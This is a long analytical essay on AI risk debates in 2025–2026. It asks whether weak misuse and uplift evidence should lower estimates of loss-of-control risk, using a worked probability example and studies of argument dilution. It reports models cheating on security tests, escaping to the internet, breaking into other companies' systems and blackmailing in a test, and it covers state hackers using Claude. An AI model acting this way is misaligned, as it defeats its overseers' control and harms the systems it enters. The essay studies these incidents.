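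A search found nobody who used RAND's May result to argue against the risk of loss of control. The result was out of date a month later, so there was little time to make that argument.

### The dispute over the espionage report

While RAND's trial was still running, Anthropic announced on 13 November 2025 that it had disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, at times making several requests a second. The company conceded that a fully autonomous attack was probably still out of reach.

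Security specialists complained that they couldn't check any of this. A report on a new attack normally includes technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same people have been in their networks. A specialist who writes as djnn pointed out that Anthropic had published none, according to the technology news site The Stack. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, made the same criticism in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, where Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers had got Claude to do things that nobody else could make it do.

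Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to suit themselves. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought Anthropic's aim was to disadvantage open models. Meta had released many such models, so it also had an interest in the outcome.

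At a House hearing in December, Anthropic's Logan Graham asked for faster safety testing by companies and government, and for a ban on selling high-performance chips to China, CyberScoop reported. Some members asked why Anthropic had taken two weeks to identify the attackers. Other analysts accepted the company's account. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* called the campaign a major escalation from earlier uses of AI to write malicious software or deceptive emails.

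The sceptics were right that outsiders could not verify the report, and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent deserves the most doubt because only Anthropic had the records behind it. The claim that Chinese hackers were using AI was much easier to believe. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published technical evidence of another suspected Chinese group using AI, as The Stack acknowledged. LeCun's charge is harder to assess. A ban on chip sales would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which publish many of the best open models, and compulsory testing could burden small developers. But Graham's proposals fell well short of banning open models, and a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that issues it.

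These were mostly credibility readings, and The Stack went furthest. It recalled that in 2024 a senior Anthropic security official had praised an earlier model for finding a software flaw that the model had apparently invented. It also quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's description of AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Clark's remark has more to do with misalignment than with hackers, so a reader could have ended up distrusting Anthropic on both subjects. Neither The Stack nor LeCun nor the security specialists argued that doubts about the espionage report made loss of control less likely.

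### How good was Mythos?

Anthropic made a much bigger claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase among them.

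Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reported that LeCun, who had left Meta by then, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He was responding to a security company, Aisle, which said that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had presented. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who found the announcement overhyped, but added that AI doesn't have to match human intelligence to cause harm. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had sounded the alarm and faced complaints that he was too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he described himself as "50/50" on the question.

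Outsiders could check more of the evidence this time. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up" from earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Its researchers distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, both of which an attacker must be able to do. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make the software do something it shouldn't.

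The review combined about 15 tests of exploiting flaws into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. According to the review, some sceptics had thought the two models were equally good because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were too easy for both models to reveal a difference.

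The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and by 262 per cent in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so companies may have found more flaws because they were looking harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main advance was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. LeCun's dismissal was therefore partly defensible about finding flaws, which Aisle had tested, but wrong about exploiting them.

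Real attacks have grown less dramatically than the test scores. In July, Will Loucks, an intelligence official at the White House's cybersecurity office, said that known software flaws had increased sharply over two years and that attackers were exploiting them faster, according to CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026). He added that speed and volume could be a threat even if the sophistication of attacks was not growing as much, because defenders have to sort through alerts more quickly.

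Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop in the summer that security companies were seeing attackers use AI to work "faster and at a slightly bigger scale" but had not yet seen the predicted flood. The National Cyber Security Centre has since reported a "marked" increase as attackers automate more of their work, according to CyberScoop.

None of this seems to have changed LeCun's mind. In June he criticised the American government for cutting off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he compared the measure to banning the printing press. His argument was about the freedom to share knowledge, so better evidence about hacking would not necessarily affect it. David Sacks conceded in April that people should take the Mythos warning seriously, but he later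 reportedly persuaded President Trump to drop the first draft of an order on testing such models. A search found no named critic of the 2025 espionage report who publicly revised their view of it in 2026, although few people announce such a change.

### What officials concluded from Mythos

Mythos was evidence of what people could do with a powerful hacking tool. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July, was different because nobody had told the models to do it. Statements made between April and July are therefore the best test of whether strong evidence about misuse alone made officials worry about loss of control.

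Most of these officials worried about hacking. On the day of the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about cyber risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vice President J. D. Vance, who had championed deregulation, was alarmed by a briefing on Mythos. He told company heads that attacks could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to Sarkari Forms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal story. Although a "kill switch" for AI sounds like a response to a machine out of control, Trump endorsed one that month in a conversation about risks to the banking system, as the Future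 of Life Institute, a campaign group, noted.

In early May Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said that the White House might require companies to prove new models safe "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and the National Security Agency would test models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualified. James Sanders of the think tank CNAS pointed out in an annotated copy, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the order covered neither biological risks nor models that companies used only internally. The omission of internal models matters for loss of control, because a model can escape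 before release.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, welcomed the testing in *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026). He discussed critical infrastructure, the sharing of information about software flaws, and possible political abuse of the testing, but not loss of control. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the think tank CSIS, said that Mythos had done "very little" to change the administration's approach. That judgment soon looked premature, because the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models later in June. The controls followed a report that people could get round one model's safeguards, which is again a worry about misuse.

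Amodei responded to the order by asking the government to go further and require outside testing for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control (Tech Policy Press, 2026). In 2023 he had told senators that the long-term risks were hard to approach through policy, so his more direct request at least coincided with strong evidence about hacking.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was the clearest exception among officials. In a letter of 13 May, which his office published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he called Mythos "only one example of a much broader challenge". He wrote that nobody had settled whether people could keep powerful AI systems under control, and asked how the government could test models for "loss of control to AI systems themselves". Three days after Trump's order, he urged officials to consider AI that improves itself without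 human help, according to Bloomberg's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

Here a legislator did move from evidence about hacking to concern about loss of control, in writing and within weeks. But Banks did not say that Mythos had changed his mind, and he may have been waiting for an occasion to raise a concern he already had. He also wanted America to be the first to build AI that makes breakthroughs in AI research, which people who fear loss of control often consider the most dangerous step.

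Thirty-five House members from both parties sent their own letter on the same day as his first (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). They agreed that the lesson of Mythos went beyond cybersecurity, and mentioned biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and AI that does AI research, but not loss of control. The emergencies they wanted the government to plan for included the theft of a model, unauthorised access to one and the release of a powerful model without proper safeguards. In all of these, the danger would come from what people did with the AI.

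### After the July break-ins

Two of those 35 members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, ten weeks after the letter. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). According to a news report on Lieu's website, the government could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer didn't intend.

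OpenAI's disclosure is the most obvious reason for the change. Its models had secretly cooperated to cheat on security tests and reached the internet twice. Staff learned of the second escape only after Hugging Face reported a break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests, in their case after a contractor wrongly left a route to the internet open. Lieu and Moran may have been drafting the bill before any of this became public, but their emphasis had clearly changed.

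Other politicians began to talk about control. On 5 August Banks asked how companies would keep their systems "controlled and contained", in a letter his office published as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Bernie Sanders spoke of "human loss of control", Common Dreams reported. A commentary on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), described the escapes as misalignment. House Democrats demanded explanations from both companies. But in their letter to Anthropic they called the incidents a matter of cybersecurity and national security, according to Rozen's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

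So officials mostly read the strong evidence narrowly, as many critics had read the weak evidence. Mythos made them worry more about hackers, but the number who spoke about loss of control grew only after models had escaped. The evidence about hacking may still have prepared them for warnings about loss of control, because a legislator who already knew that AI could hack needed less persuading that an escaped model might do damage. In a letter of 30 July, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), advocates combined the two kinds of evidence, writing that Mythos had shown AI could break through companies' defences and recalling the test in which an earlier Claude model had resorted to blackmail.

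Many security professionals saw the July incidents as a failure of ordinary precautions. Several at the Black Hat conference in August said that agents had often gotten outside their test environments, and expressed surprise that the leading companies lacked the controls to notice, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). Zack Korman, who runs a security company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the tests showed "how little care" their designers had taken. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) proposed remedies that included giving defenders access to the most advanced models. People who hold this view accept that models do things nobody asked for, but think better engineering can solve the problem.

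The White House said very little in public about the escapes. In early August Trump complained that members of Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", Rozen reported, and his officials continued to warn that stricter rules would help China.

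## What a weak uplift result implies about loss of control

A null result from an uplift study can reasonably lower someone's estimate of the risk of loss of control in two ways, so most critics and officials were a little too strict in treating evidence about misuse as evidence about misuse only. First, warnings about misuse and loss of control are both more plausible if AI's practical abilities are growing fast, so evidence against fast growth weakens both. Second, many people can't judge the arguments about loss of control for themselves and rely on the people who warn about it. If those people exaggerated the danger of misuse, it makes sense to trust them less about loss of control.

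How much either route matters depends on how strong the links are. An example with invented numbers shows how to work it out.

### A worked example

Suppose you think there is a 60 per cent chance that AI's practical abilities are growing fast. If they are, you put the chance of a serious misuse risk at five in six, and the chance of a serious loss-of-control risk at 45 per cent. If they aren't, you put misuse at zero and loss of control at 7.5 per cent.

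You then hear about an uplift study. If the misuse risk is serious, the study still has a 54 per cent chance of a null result, perhaps because it is small. If the misuse risk isn't serious, the chance of a null result is 90 per cent.

It helps to imagine 1,000 equally likely futures and count them:

| | Fast growth | Slow growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All futures** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| With serious misuse risk | 500 | 0 | 500 (50%) |
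| With serious loss-of-control risk | 270 | 30 | 300 (30%) |
| **Futures with a null result** | 360 | 360 | 720 |
| With serious misuse risk | 270 | 0 | 270 (37.5%) |
| With serious loss-of-control risk | 162 | 27 | 189 (about 26%) |

The top half follows from the starting estimates. For example, 45 per cent of the 600 fast-growth futures is 270, and 7.5 per cent of the 400 slow-growth futures is 30.

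Of the 500 futures with a serious misuse risk, 270 (54 per cent) remain after the null result. Of the 100 fast-growth futures without one, 90 (90 per cent) remain, which brings the fast-growth total to 360. Of the 400 slow-growth futures, 360 (90 per cent) remain. The misuse risk is therefore serious in 270 of the remaining 720 futures, or 37.5 per cent.

The probability of fast growth has now fallen from 60 to 50 per cent, so 360 of the 720 futures have fast growth and 360 have slow growth. Loss of control is a serious risk in 162 of the fast-growth futures (45 per cent) and 27 of the slow-growth ones (7.5 per cent), for a total of 189 out of 720, or about 26 per cent.

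The estimate for misuse has fallen by a quarter and the one for loss of control by an eighth. The second fell less because the study affects it only by changing your view of how fast AI is improving. Conclusive proof that there was no serious misuse risk would still leave 100 fast-growth futures and 400 slow-growth ones, and loss of control would be a serious risk in 75 of those 500, or 15 per cent.

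If the study had found a clear benefit from AI, then with the same numbers, the estimate for loss of control would have risen from 30 to about 40 per cent. An advocate who would cite a strong uplift result as a reason to fear loss of control more therefore has to accept that a weak result is a reason to fear it less, though usually a smaller reason.

The calculation assumes that once you know how fast AI is improving, the study's result shouldn't further change your estimate of the risk of loss of control. That may not be quite true. A null result caused by the model's refusals would be mildly reassuring about developers' ability to shape what their models do, but it would be alarming if the model had hidden its abilities.

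In practice, a weak uplift result now gives even less reason to lower the probability of loss of control than it does in the example. Someone already certain of the shared premise, that abilities are growing fast, would leave that probability at 45 per cent whatever the study found. One uplift study is also a poor measure of growth, because it tests particular models at one time, whereas growth is a change between models. By mid-2026 there was more direct evidence of growth, such as the programming agent that solved all of RAND's hacking challenges.

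### When the advocates' judgment is in doubt

The same calculation works for trust if "these advocates judge AI risk well" replaces "AI's abilities are growing fast" and the numbers stay the same. The null result then lowers your trust in the advocates from 60 to 50 per cent, and your estimate of loss of control again falls from 30 to about 26 per cent.

The drop would be larger if the advocates had confidently predicted that the experiment would show a large benefit. In the example, a null result has a 60 per cent chance even if they are good judges, so it is only weak evidence against them. Suppose that chance were 20 per cent instead, and the chance of a null result if they were bad judges were still 90 per cent. Your trust in them would then fall to 25 per cent, and your estimate of loss of control to about 17 per cent.

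The drop would also be larger if you had no other reason to believe in the danger. Someone who relied entirely on the advocates might put the chance of loss of control at 50 per cent if the advocates were good judges and at zero if they weren't. That person would also start at 30 per cent, but would fall to 12.5 per cent after the failed prediction. Someone who had studied the subject independently might put the chance at 33 per cent if the advocates were good judges and at 25.5 per cent if they weren't. That person's estimate would fall only from 30 to about 29 per cent after the original null result.

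The credibility reading can be reasonable. Its strongest version relies on a pattern rather than any single experiment, and critics can point to examples that include the much-cited MIT classroom exercise, the test tubes at the White House and Amodei's spoken forecast to the Senate. Repeated overstatement is a fair reason to discount a source. A legislator has little time to check technical claims, and a record of exaggeration is one of the few things a non-specialist can assess.

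Some people who share the fear concede part of this. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who thinks superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, says much of the writing about that risk has been bombastic or too speculative, and is sometimes "full of overconfident assertions or outright holes". He thinks this has led many people to dismiss the risk as another misleading story of doom, like earlier panics about overpopulation or the Y2K bug.

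Even advocates who never exaggerated are open to a criticism of their method. Experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory partly because they inferred too much from high scores on written tests. Arguments that loss of control is a risk often rely on a similar inference, from how a system behaves in an artificial setting to what it might do in the world. The failure of the inference from test scores is some reason to be wary of this one.

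But any loss of trust should apply to the people who made the mistake, in proportion to what they said. It would be odd, for example, to trust Soares less because a bioweapons prediction he didn't rely on had failed.

Discounting a speaker's credibility also matters less when people can check the evidence themselves. The case for misalignment rests on experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown and, since July 2026, on break-ins at real companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a well-known scenario about AI escaping human control, based his worry on this kind of behaviour. "We're catching our AIs lying," he told The New York Times in an interview that Prospect quoted. Readers can dispute his interpretation, but a study of novices growing cells isn't evidence against it.

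Other arguments concern what people will choose to build. Nielsen expects companies to make AI systems that pursue goals independently, because assistants, trading systems and military robots are more useful that way. Nielsen answers people who doubt we would ever give such systems much power by pointing out that the Soviet Union built a system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed. AI may also be hard to switch off once powerful interests depend on it. These arguments may be wrong, since people have kept control of many machines, but they don't require chatbots to be good at teaching biology.

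Nielsen is more worried about the reverse inference. People who can't believe that AI will escape human control sometimes dismiss every existential risk from AI, including the risk that humans will use it to develop a catastrophic weapon. Nielsen sees the underlying danger as the power that superintelligence would provide, whoever uses it. On this view the two risks are closely related, but a null result with today's chatbots still matters little to the argument, which starts by assuming that superintelligence exists.

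The forecasters who learned the results of the 2026 laboratory trial answered only questions about disease outbreaks, so their modest revision can't show how much such a result changes people's views on loss of control.

### Do weak arguments weaken strong ones?

People don't always combine arguments as the probability example suggests they should. Some psychologists think we tend to average them, so a weak argument makes a strong one less persuasive. If so, an advocate who adds a weak claim about bioweapons to a better case about loss of control may persuade fewer people, even if nobody runs an uplift study.

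The best-known evidence comes from drug advertising. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reported six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In the first, 804 people listened to a real commercial for an antidepressant. Half heard the full 78-second version, and the rest heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the longer list rated the side effects as less severe overall, although they remembered more of the serious ones.

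Across their experiments, Sivanathan and Kakkar estimated the effect at a fairly small 0.285 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). It disappeared when they printed the serious side effects in larger, bold red type, as one would expect if people had been giving every item similar weight. The evidence that dilution made the drugs more attractive is weaker. In several experiments the longer list didn't directly increase the drug's appeal, and the researchers inferred an indirect effect from the lower severity ratings.

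Judging side effects is quite different from judging a case for a law. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) came closer to the latter with four small experiments on persuasion. In one, young adults read an advertisement for an annual health check. Those who saw only a strong argument, that the check could detect disease early, rated it 3.56 out of 5. When the advertisement also contained three very weak arguments, such as a free video about cholesterol, the rating fell to 3.11. With three moderately good arguments instead, it rose to 4.07.

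On this evidence, an extra argument does harm only if the audience finds it clearly weak. Many legislators found the bioweapon scenario compelling in 2023, so it may have helped the wider case at the time and hurt it only among people who later heard about the null results. Obermaier and Koch didn't test arguments that seem strong at first and weak later. They also used topics that people cared little about and always put the weak arguments first.

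Attempts to repeat the basic finding have had mixed results. TED's *How to make your arguments stronger* illustrates dilution with two students who study for the same number of hours, but for whom people predict different grades after reading irrelevant details about one student's life. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered test of grade predictions with 796 people. They found no dilution and concluded that the effect is "not as robust as has been claimed". Their study tested irrelevant information rather than weak arguments, so it doesn't refute the advertising experiments, but it makes a general law of averaging harder to believe.

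The most relevant test is *When Less is More*, a preprint whose topics included AI regulation. In the first study, adding a weak argument seemed to reduce persuasion, but the second study failed to replicate this. In the third, a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against people's initial position. This might apply to a legislator who already distrusts AI regulation, but one positive result after a failed replication is weak evidence for choosing a strategy.

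A long list of dangers may also make the speaker seem to be trying too hard. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that giving more arguments makes a speaker seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. One of the researchers wrote in an article for the Rotman School of Management that the two effects can cancel out. The finding fits Soares's point that listeners notice when an advocate's stated reason isn't the main one, though the study didn't test hidden motives.

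How listeners group the arguments may also matter. According to *Top 10 reasons*, averaging may be more likely when people see what they are judging as parts of a single whole, such as a product or a person. A legislator who hears bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control grouped together as "AI risk" might therefore discount all three when one looks weak. Advocates could make this less likely by presenting them as separate claims, each with its own evidence, which would also be more accurate.

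### Why leading sceptics doubt loss of control

If weak uplift results were an important reason for doubting loss of control, the most careful sceptical arguments should feature them prominently. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made one such argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Kapoor knew the uplift evidence well, having led the February 2024 paper on the marginal risk of open models.

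Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and divide the path to disaster into two steps. Increasingly capable systems first gain a great deal of power, and then people lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can prevent the first step, while those who fear superintelligence tend to think it can't, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals.

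Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that organisations give important work to a system only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them or ignores traffic laws, the owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. The obvious objection is that a deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power. They grant that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on outside defences if these methods miss it.

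They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that further research could tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. So evidence could change their minds, but it would have to be evidence about how AI systems behave and how much power people give them.

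Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the risk of bioweapons is real", but they don't think AI deserves special blame for it, any more than the internet does. They would restrict dangerous materials and equipment whether or not an attacker used a chatbot. Since they take misuse more seriously than catastrophic misalignment, doubts about misuse can hardly explain their doubts about misalignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite uplift studies of professionals doing ordinary work, which generally find modest benefits, to show that test scores exaggerate AI's usefulness. A critic could extend this argument to the 2026 laboratory trial and say that if high capability often fails to produce practical results, it may also fail to produce power. This is the best argument for connecting the trial with loss of control, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't make it. Its weakness is that an AI system acting alone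 on a computer network doesn't depend on a beginner's hands and judgment.

The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. In 2026 they replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The outcome of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The paper calls for governments to help the defenders, for example by screening DNA orders and strengthening the computer systems of hospitals and schools.

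That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said they expected capabilities to continue improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. To test this, they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This result is much more relevant evidence for a sceptic than an uplift study, because it concerns what AI can do without people. It may go out of date quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

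In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, none of which is about whether chatbots help people make weapons. The six include the claims that AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is a meaningless or impossible idea, and that people can control AI without aligning it.

In the remarks Nielsen collected, blunter sceptics don't rely on weapons experiments either. Yann LeCun said that superintelligence "will be under our control", and Andrew Ng compared worrying about extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The investor Marc Andreessen likened belief in existential risk from AI to an apocalyptic cult, which attacks the believers more than their arguments.
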